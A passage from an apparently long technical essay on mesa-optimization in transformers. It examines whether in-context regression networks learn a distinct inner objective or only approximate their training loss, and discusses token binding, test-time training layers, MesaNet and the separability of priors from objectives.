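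A network might also resemble ridge only because it was trained on too few prompts from each task. To check, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per training step and measured the transformer's distance from each of the two predictors. They defined distance as the mean squared difference between predictions, divided by the number of dimensions. More prompts per task should bring a network closer to the pool predictor, and they did with pools of up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks or more, the extra data brought the transformer closer to ridge, on both pool tasks and new ones. The paper plots these distances but doesn't give their values, so its argument rests on the direction in which they moved.

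Raventós and colleagues use the term "task diversity threshold" for the point where the direction changes. The threshold was the same when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the number of prompts per step. It rose only moderately with the number of dimensions, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in eight dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32.

Even 32,768 points cover an eight-dimensional space thinly, so at the threshold the pool predictor was still much worse than ridge on new tasks. On tasks halfway between two pool tasks, the transformer did as well as ridge, while the pool predictor did clearly worse.

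Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with a predictor whose prior consists of blurred points, as the transformer's would if it had memorized the pool imprecisely. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this predictor when the pool contained at least $2^{13}$ tasks.

The Gaussian prior doesn't seem to be built into the architecture either. When the researchers drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which produces more weights near zero and more very large ones, they found the same threshold. Past it, the networks approached the best predictor for Laplace tasks, so they had apparently learned the distribution from the pool.

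All of this evidence comes from comparing predictions, but two different priors can lead to the same average prediction, as Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* To look for the prior more directly, they let a trained network generate a long series of targets with no examples to start from, fit a weight vector to the result, and repeat. Each fitted vector is approximately a draw from the network's implied prior. The diversity threshold appeared in these draws too, which makes it more likely that the prior itself changes and that the threshold is not a quirk of how researchers measure predictions.

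### Ridge first, the pool later

Panwar and colleagues had noticed that some transformers generalize to a large set of tasks early in training and later lose this ability. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this pattern in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), using a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights. The tasks again had eight dimensions and up to 16 examples, with a noise variance of 0.125.

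By the end of training, networks trained on pools of up to 128 tasks behaved like the pool predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge. But for pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards ridge's, then rose again as the networks moved towards the pool predictor. The error started rising after about 2,600 of the 150,000 training steps with 16 tasks and after about 14,700 with 128.

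Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they borrow from a theory of Bayesian inference over network weights. In that theory, the total cost of a solution after $n$ samples is roughly

$$n \cdot \text{loss} + \log n \cdot \text{complexity}.$$

The loss term grows faster with the number of samples than the complexity term does, so a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can be favoured at first, but not indefinitely. Suppose the pool predictor's complexity is higher than ridge's by 50 and its loss is lower by 0.01. The pool predictor then becomes favoured at about 55,000 samples, or at about 670,000 if its loss is lower by only 0.001. A larger pool both shrinks the difference in loss and makes the pool predictor more complex, so ridge should stay favoured up to a larger number of samples.

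To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity from how much small random changes to the weights raise the loss. The estimate for networks that had learned the pool rose with pool size and passed the estimate for ridge at about the size where the temporary ridge stage first appeared. This supports the explanation, but the theory describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. The estimates also stopped rising once the pool exceeded 32 tasks, which they take as a sign that the networks' version of the pool predictor may have been incomplete.

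Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They treat each output as a weighted average of the pool predictor's and the generalizing predictor's, which for regression is ridge. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of the pool predictor are

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

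Here $\Delta L$ is the pool predictor's advantage in training loss. The second term is the penalty for its extra complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The pool predictor needs a list of all the tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. By fitting only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, they accounted for about 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions. In a simpler task, where the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn, adding urns delayed the switch to the pool predictor, and the delay grew more than proportionally to the number of urns.

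Neither explanation is based on what the network computes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined this in two-layer transformers trained on a pool of Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next state depends only on the current one. They removed connections inside the networks one at a time and measured how the outputs changed. In networks that generalized, the second attention layer found earlier occurrences of the current state and read which states had followed them. Networks that had memorized the pool instead summarized the whole sequence to identify its chain, then retrieved that chain's probabilities from their weights. These different circuits suggest that a generalizing network is not just a memorizing one with poor precision. However, the task isn't regression, so the ridge-like networks may work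 differently.

Gibson and colleagues describe two thresholds. Below the first, the networks never reached the best generalizing solution because the memorizing circuit developed sooner. Between the two, they generalized for a while and then memorized. The time they spent generalizing grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the second threshold. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above the second threshold generalization lasts indefinitely, because the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve the chains.

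### Departure or approximation error

One reading of these results is that the network has learned its own objective. On this reading, it minimises a ridge loss, which has a different minimiser from the training loss even on training prompts, with no distribution shift.

The other reading is that the network hasn't reached the minimum of its training loss, because it is too small or hasn't trained long enough. Every real network has some error of this kind, and we don't usually call it a second objective.

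The readings predict different effects from longer training and larger networks. If the network is only falling short of the pool predictor, longer training should bring it closer, and larger networks should match the pool predictor for larger pools. If ridge is a stable criterion of its own, longer training should keep the network at ridge or move it closer to ridge, and extra capacity shouldn't raise the threshold.

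For pools below the threshold, the results on longer training clearly favour approximation error. Carroll et al., Wurgaft et al. and Gibson et al. all saw networks generalize and then move to the pool predictor.

The evidence above the threshold is harder to interpret. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller, four-layer network, whose threshold was about $2^{11.5}$ tasks (roughly 2,900), for two million steps instead of 500,000. The threshold didn't move. For most pools below it, the training time at which the network was closest to ridge grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks in the pool, so a pool four times as large took about 1.9 times as long. Near the threshold this pattern did not hold, and the networks kept getting closer to ridge until training ended. The researchers concluded that underfitting alone could not explain the transition.

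This is good evidence against a simple lack of training, but later work weakens it. If the time before memorization grows faster than linearly with pool size, or without limit as the pool nears a threshold, we should expect a break in the earlier pattern. Moving closer to ridge isn't decisive either, since networks with small pools also move closer to it before moving away.

Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute the idea that networks past the threshold only approach ridge. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors, but approached the pool predictor faster. For example, suppose the two predictors are 1 apart, and a network starts 0.30 from ridge and 1.00 from the pool predictor. If it moves to 0.20 and 0.85, it is 0.10 closer to ridge and 0.15 closer to the pool predictor. The results suggest a slow drift towards the pool. But "refutation"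 seems too strong, because these pools are far smaller than the 32,768 tasks of the original claim, and the networks hadn't yet begun to move away from ridge.

The drift might also never finish. When Wurgaft and colleagues kept the training step size constant, some networks levelled off before they reached the pool predictor. Gradually reducing the step size helped in some runs, but small changes to the schedule could undo the benefit. Conversely, a network that seems stable may still change with more training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a network can solve either from its prompt or from its weights. In-context learning emerged on this task, then disappeared after long training.

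The results on network size also tend to support the approximation-error explanation. Adding or widening layers raised the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' smaller network. Carroll and colleagues found that the threshold rose slightly with size, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more. The exception is Raventós and colleagues' main network, where extra width made no difference.

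The networks probably did not just run out of room to store the tasks. Carroll and colleagues' networks stopped matching the pool predictor at around 182 to 256 tasks. A list of 256 tasks with eight weights each contains 2,048 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters. But a network must also compare every stored task with the prompt, which may be much harder in two layers. Carroll and colleagues considered limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to learn late in training as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

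### Why falling short looks like ridge

The approximation-error reading does not yet explain why networks that fall short of the pool predictor end up so close to ridge regression. A network could miss the pool predictor in many ways, most of which would make it predict badly on new tasks.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an answer that also works in the toy pool. With one example whose input is 1, the pool predictor's weight is $\tanh(y)$, a curve that is steep near zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. Suppose a learner can only fit a straight line to this curve. Over prompts from the pool, the average of $y^2$ is 2 (1 from the weight and 1 from the noise) and the average of $w_*y$ is 1, so the best line is

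$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w_* y]}{\mathbb{E}[y^2]}\,y = \frac{y}{2}.$$

This is exactly ridge with a penalty of 1. For $y = 3$ it gives 1.5, although no task in the pool has a weight above 1. The line depends only on the pool's mean and variance, which here match those of a standard Gaussian. A learner needs the curved part of $\tanh(y)$ to tell that the pool contains only two tasks.

Turnbull and Simon derived a more general version for kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features. As training data grows, these models first learn the simple polynomial parts of the pool predictor, at which point they are close to ridge. They then learn the more complicated parts, which depend on finer details of the pool, and their error on new tasks rises. Turnbull and Simon conclude that, if this case is typical, the generalizing solution is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution".

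They also tested transformers. When they removed the finer statistical differences between the pool and a Gaussian but kept the number of tasks the same, the transformers took much longer to memorize. This suggests that the number of tasks matters mainly because larger pools look more like the distribution they came from. That explanation would also fit the Laplace result, since a large enough pool drawn from a Laplace distribution would share its finer statistics.

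Overall, approximation error is therefore the better explanation. It accounts for the temporary ridge stage, the effect of network size and the resemblance to ridge, whereas a stable departure accounts only for the networks above the threshold, and those may not have finished training. But some networks might stay at ridge however long they trained.

Even so, appealing to approximation error doesn't fully defend the claim that the inner and outer objectives must agree on the training data. That claim holds for a flexible network that has reached the minimum of its training loss. Raventós and colleagues' networks had not reached that minimum even after seeing each task thousands of times. Their error was also systematic, because they consistently made the predictions that follow from a different prior.

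### Better predictions on new tasks

The maze agent's learned criterion fails on new data. Here, by contrast, the network that fails to minimise its training loss does better on new tasks than the one that minimises it, which does badly.

Whether this is a departure again depends on how we define the base objective. If it is the expected error over the training distribution, which contains only the pool's tasks, the pool predictor minimises it and ridge does not. But the pool is itself a sample from a Gaussian. If the experimenter wants low error on any task from that Gaussian, ridge minimises the objective and the pool predictor has overfitted to the sample. Gibson and colleagues also interpret the later switch to memorization in their networks as a form of overfitting.

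The benefit therefore arises because the networks' prior matches the distribution the pool was drawn from. If the experimenter used the networks only on the 32,768 tasks in the pool, the same behaviour would make their predictions worse than they could be.

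## How the network turns a prompt into a loss

The first premise of the objection is that the inner loss is squared error on the prompt's examples. In the regression experiments, the examples are obvious because every training prompt has the same layout of inputs and targets. A plain sequence of observations has no such layout, so something has to determine which items count as inputs and which as targets before a network can fit anything to them. If the network's weights do this, the prompt alone doesn't determine the loss.

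### From a sequence to pairs

This question arises in the experiments of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, who trained small transformers to predict sequences. In their simplest task, each observation $s_{t+1}$ is $W_* s_t$ plus noise. The matrix $W_*$ is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and the researchers drew a new one for every sequence. The base objective is the error on each next observation, summed over the sequence and averaged over sequences:

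$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left\|s_{t+1} - f_\theta(s_1,\dots,s_t)\right\|^2\right].$$

Their hypothesis is that the trained network fits a linear map $\Phi$ to the sequence so far by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\left\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\right\|^2,$$

and then predicts $\Phi s_t$. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the loss is lowest at $\Phi = 2$, and the prediction is 8. A regularized version adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared entries of $\Phi$, which makes it a ridge loss.

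The 2022 construction needs an input and its target in the same token, but here each token contains only one observation. So if the hypothesis is right, the early layers must join neighbouring observations into pairs, a step called token binding. The evidence for this step is good. From the first layer's output at position 50, a linear probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but it could not do the same for much older observations. The first layer also attended to the current and previous positions regardless of the data.

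The binding depended on the training data. In some tasks each observation revealed only part of the system's state, so one past observation was not enough for a good prediction. Networks trained on these tasks kept about four available instead of one. In tasks with nonlinear dynamics, the early feed-forward layers learned features like those of the system that generated the data, so the later layers could fit a linear map to the features.

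Two networks could therefore derive different losses from the same prompt. Given the sequence 1, 2, −1, −2, a network that pairs each observation with the next would fit 1 → 2, 2 → −1 and −1 → −2. A network that pairs every two consecutive observations with the one that follows would presumably fit (1, 2) → −1 and (2, −1) → −2.

### Whether later layers reduce that loss

The evidence is strongest for a single layer of linear attention that receives its tokens already paired. After training, its weights closely matched those of the construction, and one gradient step on $L_t$, with a learned step size and starting map, perfectly reproduced the layer's outputs.

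Six-layer linear models were harder to interpret. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations in a layer) with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, and averaging this compressed version with the trained weights barely changed the model's performance. But they could not map the compressed formula exactly onto their theoretical algorithm, so they used probes. They found that the next observation became easier to recover in deeper layers, as did a version of the current input corrected for the curvature of $L_t$. We would expect this if the layers were gradually reducing $L_t$ and also preconditioning it.

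For ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, the main evidence is a comparison of errors. As the context grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as the theoretical algorithm's errors did after three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own accuracy, not to imitate the network, so this agreement is more convincing than a fitted curve would be. However, it shows only that the network and the algorithm perform similarly.

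They also replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to reproduce their outputs. With enough input dimensions, this did little harm from the second layer onwards, which makes a linear fitting procedure more plausible in those layers. The first layer could not be replaced, which would be expected if it copies tokens.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe the learned procedure as inference under the correct prior. That description is slightly too strong, because ridge regression assumes a Gaussian prior, but every map in training was orthogonal.

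### Pairs that the user did not intend

The researchers then gave the trained transformers a regression task without changing their weights. They drew a new orthogonal matrix $W$ and random inputs $x_i$, computed $y_i = Wx_i$, and arranged the inputs and targets in the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$. They scored only the predictions of the targets $y_i$. Both the sequences and the scoring therefore differed from those in training.

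The error fell as the number of examples grew, so the networks did learn from the examples. However, they did worse than proper regression would. Von Oswald and colleagues traced this to token binding, which joins every observation to the next one. It correctly pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$, but it also pairs $y_1$ with $x_2$, an unrelated input. A set of $n$ examples therefore produces $n$ correct pairs and $n-1$ spurious ones. (A further query adds one more spurious pair, from the last target to the query.)

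The error also rose briefly before it fell, a pattern called early ascent that researchers have seen in large language models. To check the explanation, von Oswald and colleagues ran ordinary least squares on the correct and spurious pairs together, which produced a similar error curve, including the early rise. The rise probably occurs because the targets of the spurious pairs are effectively random, and fitting a few random targets closely can require large weights.

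A scalar example shows how much harm the extra pairs can do. Take the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which follow the rule "double the input". For a single weight, least squares divides the sum of input times target by the sum of squared inputs. The correct pairs give

$$w = \frac{1\cdot 2 + (-1)(-2)}{1 + 1} = 2.$$

The model's pairs are (1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, −2), which give

$$w = \frac{1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot(-1) + (-1)(-2)}{1 + 4 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

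For an input of 3, the first weight predicts 6 and the second predicts 1.

The problem persists in longer prompts. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian and $W$ is orthogonal, as in the experiment. In a long prompt, about half the pairs are correct and half are spurious. For correct pairs, the average of target times input is $\mathbb{E}[y_i x_i^\top] = W$. For spurious pairs, it is $\mathbb{E}[x_{i+1}y_i^\top] = 0$, because $x_{i+1}$ is independent of $y_i$ and has mean zero. The average over all pairs is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}W$.

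Least squares multiplies this average by the inverse of the average of input times input. That second average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[x_i x_i^\top] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[y_i y_i^\top] = \tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}WW^\top = I,$$

so the fitted map tends to $\tfrac{1}{2}W$. Every prediction is half the right size, and the squared error remains a quarter of what it would be if the network always predicted zero. More examples only bring the fit closer to the wrong map. (For a scalar rule $w$ that isn't orthogonal, the limit is $w/(1+w^2)$, which is 0.4 for the doubling rule.)

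Plain least squares fails to recover $W$ partly because of the pairing and partly because it doesn't restrict the fit to orthogonal maps, even though all the maps in training were orthogonal. A learner that considered only orthogonal maps would recover $W$ from the same mixture of pairs. Orthogonal maps don't change the length of an input, so their squared error depends only on how well they agree with the average of target times input, which points towards $W$.

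Von Oswald and colleagues put a separator token after each example and tuned its vector on the regression task without changing the network's weights. This reduced the error considerably, and adding a tuned token at the start of the prompt seemed to reduce it further when there were few examples. It isn't obvious why the separator works. If binding treated it as another observation, least squares would still tend to at most half the right map, because each $y_i$ would still be an input with an unrelated target. The separator therefore probably changes how the early layers form pairs, or how later layers use them.

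### Next-token error or the user's regression error

The inner loss $L_t$ differs from the regression task that a user set, but it still has the form of next-token error. It measures how well a linear map predicts each item of the prompt from the item before it, much as the training loss measures how well the network predicts each item from everything before it.

The difference matters when we score the result. The table gives the average squared error per example in a long prompt, divided by the number of dimensions, for three ways of predicting the sequence.

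| Prediction | Error on targets $y_i$ | Error on next inputs $x_{i+1}$ | Total next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply $W$ to every item | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Apply $\tfrac{1}{2}W$ to every item | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Apply $W$ to inputs, predict zero after targets | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A user who wants regression cares only about the first column of errors, where $W$ is perfect and $\tfrac{1}{2}W$ is poor. But $\tfrac{1}{2}W$ has a lower total next-token error than $W$, and the lowest of any single linear map. Whether the network has departed from its base objective therefore depends on how we extend that objective to new data. The most literal extension scores every next item, and under it the inner loss ranks linear maps correctly. The network still does worse than a predictor that distinguishes inputs from targets.

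This counts against the idea that the prompt sets the loss, but it isn't a clean example of a mesa-objective that conflicts with the base objective. In training, "fit every neighbouring pair" and "fit each input to its own target" pick out the same pairs, because every observation determines the next one apart from noise. The two rules differ only on a different kind of prompt, much as the two maze agents differ when the door is blue. A long regression prompt also contains evidence of the change, since every second pair fits one map exactly and the others don't. Like the single layer that received inputs on a new scale, the learned procedure doesn't use that evidence.

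### When training produces plain least squares

The one-layer result of 2023 combined an experiment with a construction. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out when training leads to that construction. They analyzed a single layer of linear attention that receives paired tokens and is trained on noise-free sequences in which $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$. Each $W$ is diagonal and rotates every coordinate separately in the complex plane, so the coordinates' magnitudes never change. Training uses infinitesimally small gradient steps from a suitably structured initialization.

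The outcome of training depends on how the first item of each sequence is drawn. Zheng and colleagues prove that if its coordinates are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and finite moments, training leads to a network that performs one step of gradient descent on plain least squares, starting from zero. A standard Gaussian meets this condition.

However, the resulting procedure predicts badly on those Gaussian sequences. On average, each coordinate of the prediction is only a fifth of its true value, however long the training and test sequences are. One coordinate is enough to see why. If its size is $a$ throughout a sequence, a step with fixed size $g$ predicts $ga^2$ times the right value, with squared error $a^2(ga^2-1)^2$. Averaging over sequences and minimising gives

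$$g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^4]}{\mathbb{E}[a^6]} = \frac{3}{15} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

The layer therefore predicts 20% of the right value for a coordinate of size 1, 80% for size 2 and 180% for size 3. Each sequence keeps the scale it started with, so extra context doesn't average out the differences between sequences. In regression, every example has a fresh input, so the average squared input is nearly the same in all long prompts and one step size can work for all of them.

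Zheng and colleagues also give the exact condition under which the trained layer predicts the next item correctly. Few common distributions satisfy it. In one that does, the first item of every sequence has a single nonzero coordinate, whose absolute value is always the same, so one step size is right for every sequence.

When Zheng and colleagues instead started every sequence with a vector of ones, they proved that training doesn't produce plain gradient descent on least squares. Their simulations suggest that the layer learns a preconditioned version. So even for linear sequences and a single layer, whether "gradient descent on least squares" accurately describes the layer depends on the training data. In the Gaussian case, the layer again misses the least-squares minimiser because it takes only one step, though they note that deeper models may avoid this problem.

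### Layers with a built-in inner loss

In all these networks, researchers have had to infer the inner loss. Some newer architectures have one written into them. Von Oswald and colleagues introduced an early example in their 2023 paper, the mesa-layer, which replaces an attention layer with an exact least-squares solver. At each position it computes

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\left\|v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'}\right\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Phi\|^2$$

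and outputs $\hat\Phi_t q_t$. The keys $k$ and values $v$, still learned projections of the tokens, now serve as inputs and targets.

The mesa-layer was also meant to test the hypothesis that ordinary transformers slowly approximate a least-squares solution. If they do, a layer that computes the solution directly should do at least as well. A two-layer model, with one softmax layer to bind tokens and one mesa-layer to fit them, predicted the synthetic sequences better than any other model tested, and deeper softmax transformers approached its performance. This result fits the hypothesis but is indirect evidence, because a least-squares solver should do well on tasks that least squares can solve, regardless of how ordinary transformers work.

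Test-time training layers use the same idea with gradient steps. In the version by Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, the layer's memory is itself a small model $f$ with weights $W$, which the layer updates as it reads. The inner loss for a token $x_t$ is

$$\ell(W; x_t) = \left\|f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t\right\|^2.$$

The layer changes only $W$ as it processes the prompt. Ordinary training sets the projections $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ and the rest of the network to improve next-token prediction. Sun and colleagues describe this outer training as selecting an inner task from a family of possible tasks. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes that in later versions, training also sets other parts of the inner problem, such as its learning rates and the gates that control forgetting.

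The inner and outer losses are different here. The outer loss of a language model is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. The inner loss is a squared distance between two internal vectors. Neither vector has to represent the next word, and training doesn't reward a low inner loss for its own sake. If $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ were both zero, a linear inner model would have zero inner loss on every text, but the layer would store nothing useful.

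Designers have some choice over the form of this loss. In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) present a framework in which the designer chooses the kind of memory, its inner objective, a rule for retaining old information and an optimizer. They found that almost all existing sequence models fit the framework with one of two objectives, either squared error or the dot product of prediction and value, which rewards a prediction for pointing in the same direction as the value. They built new models with other objectives, including the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, and report that some of their models outperform transformers on particular tasks. Models trained on next-token prediction can therefore have different inner losses, which the outer loss doesn't determine.

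The inner loss can also be the same as the outer loss. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that updates some of its weights on its own next-token loss as it reads. The objection's description is true of this model by construction. In models with 760 million parameters, changing from a key-value loss to the next-token loss cut the test loss from 2.819 to 2.806. This gain of 0.013 is modest, but larger than the 0.008 by which the key-value version had improved on a model with no such updates. The built-in key-value loss was therefore useful, but it was not the best inner loss for the outer task.

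### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer had to process tokens one after another, which made it too slow for large models. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) developed a version that can process many positions in parallel. It finds the least-squares solution with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver, and can learn to give older tokens less weight. They trained language models with up to one billion parameters and compared them with models using other architectures, keeping the overall structure, data and number of parameters the same.

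The main comparison was with recurrent models, which compress the past into a memory of fixed size. On six language-modelling benchmarks, the largest MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 (lower is better), against 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, a strong recurrent model that takes one gradient step per token. MesaNet's average was roughly the same as a transformer's, but it did better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. It was also much worse than the transformer at recalling information from its context, with an accuracy of 41.8% against 52.3%, although it beat the other recurrent models. On tasks where a model learns to unscramble words from examples, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%. MesaNet needs extra computation to run its solver.

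Training set up very different inner problems within a model. In almost every layer, some heads' problems became harder to solve as the text grew longer, while other heads' problems stayed easy. Each head therefore has its own in-context loss, with its own keys, values and regularizer, and there is no single loss for the whole network. The model's prediction depends on all of these losses together.

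### Whether reducing the inner loss is what helps

These layers were built to reduce a known loss, but that doesn't mean they are useful because they reduce it. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein et al., 2026) tested this in two models, LaCT and ViTTT, whose inner loss is the negative dot product of prediction and value.

Liu and colleagues first let trained models take more inner gradient steps than in training. This lowered the inner loss but made the models worse at their tasks. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they explain, the rest of the network had adapted to the original number of steps. Cutting MesaNet's solver steps below the 30 used in training made its predictions worse, especially late in a text, but that could also be partly due to a mismatch with training.

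In their second test, Liu and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training new models from scratch with the sign of the inner update reversed. The inner loss rose, as expected, but the language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and image classification accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. They conclude that these layers don't work by memorizing key-value pairs, and show that the layers can be rewritten as a form of linear attention if the inner model ends in a linear layer without a constant term.

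In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) explains the second result. With a dot-product loss and a linear memory $w$, descent adds $\eta vk$ to the memory for each pair and ascent subtracts it. If the memory's starting value and the weight that reads it out also change sign, the output is the same. Training can therefore compensate for the reversed update. Success with ascent shows that we can't tell from the layer's outputs whether it is minimising or maximising this loss, but it doesn't show that the memory is useless.

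Squared error doesn't have this symmetry, because its update also subtracts the current prediction. Suppose the memory starts at zero and we write a key of 1 and a value of 2 twice, with a step size of 0.5. The dot-product update brings the memory to 1 and then 2, and adds 1 with every further repetition. The squared-error update brings it to 1 and then 1.5, and approaches 2. If we reverse the squared-error update and also flip the sign of the memory, we get 1 and then 2.5, because the update now adds the current prediction instead of subtracting it.

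Hu measured how much this correction contributes in trained test-time training models, which use a squared error, though with an extra normalization step. On about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, removing the prediction from the update raised perplexity by about 3%, from 12.77 to 13.15 in the smaller of two models. Stopping all inner updates raised it more than fourfold. Reversing the updates without retraining raised it to about 2,600.

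These models clearly depend on their inner updates, but much less on the part that compares a prediction with its target. The measurement covers one book, and the remaining update still depends on the memory's state because of the normalization, so 3% isn't a general estimate of how much error correction helps. MesaNet's small advantage over Gated DeltaNet suggests that solving the inner problem more fully can help somewhat. But MesaNet's loss also covers the whole past instead of only the latest token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fuller solution.

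### Why a built-in loss is weaker evidence

Layers with a built-in loss disprove the general claim that a sequence model's inner loss must be its training loss applied to the prompt. They are weaker evidence about mesa-objectives, which concern optimization that training produces. An untrained MesaNet with random projections already solves a least-squares problem at every token, so its inner optimizer is no evidence of what training tends to create. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes the fitted model in such layers as arising from the "very structure of the recurrence".

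In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues relate their work to mesa-optimization by arguing that next-token training discovers the inner objectives but not the optimizers. This is partly right. Training sets the keys, the values, the strength of the regularizer and how quickly old data lose their influence, and different settings can turn the same text into very different regression problems. But training can't replace squared error with another loss or remove the optimization.

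The transformers trained on sequences in 2023 are better evidence on this point, because their architecture didn't force them to bind neighbouring tokens or fit a linear map. We are less certain what those networks compute, but any inner loss they have came from training.

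## Whether a different prior is a different objective

The objector can accept that learned priors cause bad predictions on new data and still deny that they give a network a distinct objective. Suppose a weather forecaster moves from Cairo to London and keeps using Cairo's rainfall statistics. Her forecasts will be bad, but she still has the same goal as her new colleagues, which is to predict the weather. By the same reasoning, when the ridge network gives a weight of 1 even though tasks have variance 9, its error comes from an outdated assumption about tasks rather than a new objective.

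The argument has four premises.

1. The network's criterion for a good prediction is low squared error, as in the base objective.
2. The network's prior is an assumption about which tasks are likely.
3. Two predictors with the same criterion have the same objective, even if they make different assumptions about the facts.
4. The network's predictions differ from the best ones only because of its prior.

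Premise 3 is hard to deny, since otherwise people would change their goals whenever they learned something. Hubinger and colleagues also allow for an optimizer that is robustly aligned but makes mistakes that are bad for the base objective. Premise 2 follows standard practice in statistics. For example, *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) interprets the ridge penalty as a prior that centres every coefficient on zero, and a larger penalty as a tighter prior. But premises 1 and 2 both assume that we can tell the criterion in the network's computation apart from the assumptions.

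### A sum without labels

For the prompt (1, 2), ridge regression minimises

$$(2-w)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

In the Bayesian derivation, the second term, $\lambda w^2$, comes from the probability of each task. But an engineer tuning a motor might minimise the same sum because large settings wear out the motor, even if she considers them just as likely to fit the data. For her, the penalty is part of the goal. A network that minimises this sum needs only the total, and the formula doesn't show whether the penalty represents a belief or part of the goal.

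The problem also arises with penalties other than ridge. Gribonval and Machart point out in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* that a penalty alone doesn't determine a prior, because a Bayesian estimate also depends on a loss that specifies how bad each error is. For some penalties, the same estimates are optimal under two different priors, each paired with a different loss.

The two-task pool from earlier, with weights of −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1, is a good example. For one input of 1 with target $y$, the pool predictor gives $\tanh(y)$, the answer with the lowest expected squared error. The same answer also minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-w)^2 + \varphi(w)$, where

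$$\varphi(w) = w\,\operatorname{artanh}(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-w^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

for weights between −1 and 1. (To check this, set the derivative of the sum to zero, which gives $\operatorname{artanh}(w) = y$.) If we read $\varphi$ as the negative logarithm of a prior, we get a completely different set of assumptions. The hidden weight can now lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and it is most likely to be near 0. The criterion changes too, because the estimate is now the single most probable weight, with no credit for a near miss. Both accounts predict the same output for every target.

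This example doesn't apply to ridge itself. *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression* notes that the posterior mean and the most probable value coincide when the prior is normal, so both ways of interpreting the ridge penalty lead to the same prior.

The objector also can't always rescue premises 1 and 2 by choosing a suitable prior. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* shows that only certain penalties give the lowest mean squared error under some prior. Gribonval and Machart add that with Gaussian noise and an invertible matrix of inputs, this rules out every non-smooth penalty, including the sum of absolute weights used in the lasso. A network that fitted its examples with the lasso therefore couldn't be an ideal minimiser of expected squared error under any prior.

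### Rubin's weights

Decision theorists have studied a closely related problem, the nonseparability of utility from prior. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and the standard theory says that a rational person maximises its expected value. In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin looked for a consistent alternative by weakening the conditions on rational choice as far as possible. Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, explains that Rubin's conditions still led to maximising utility but didn't separate utility from probability.

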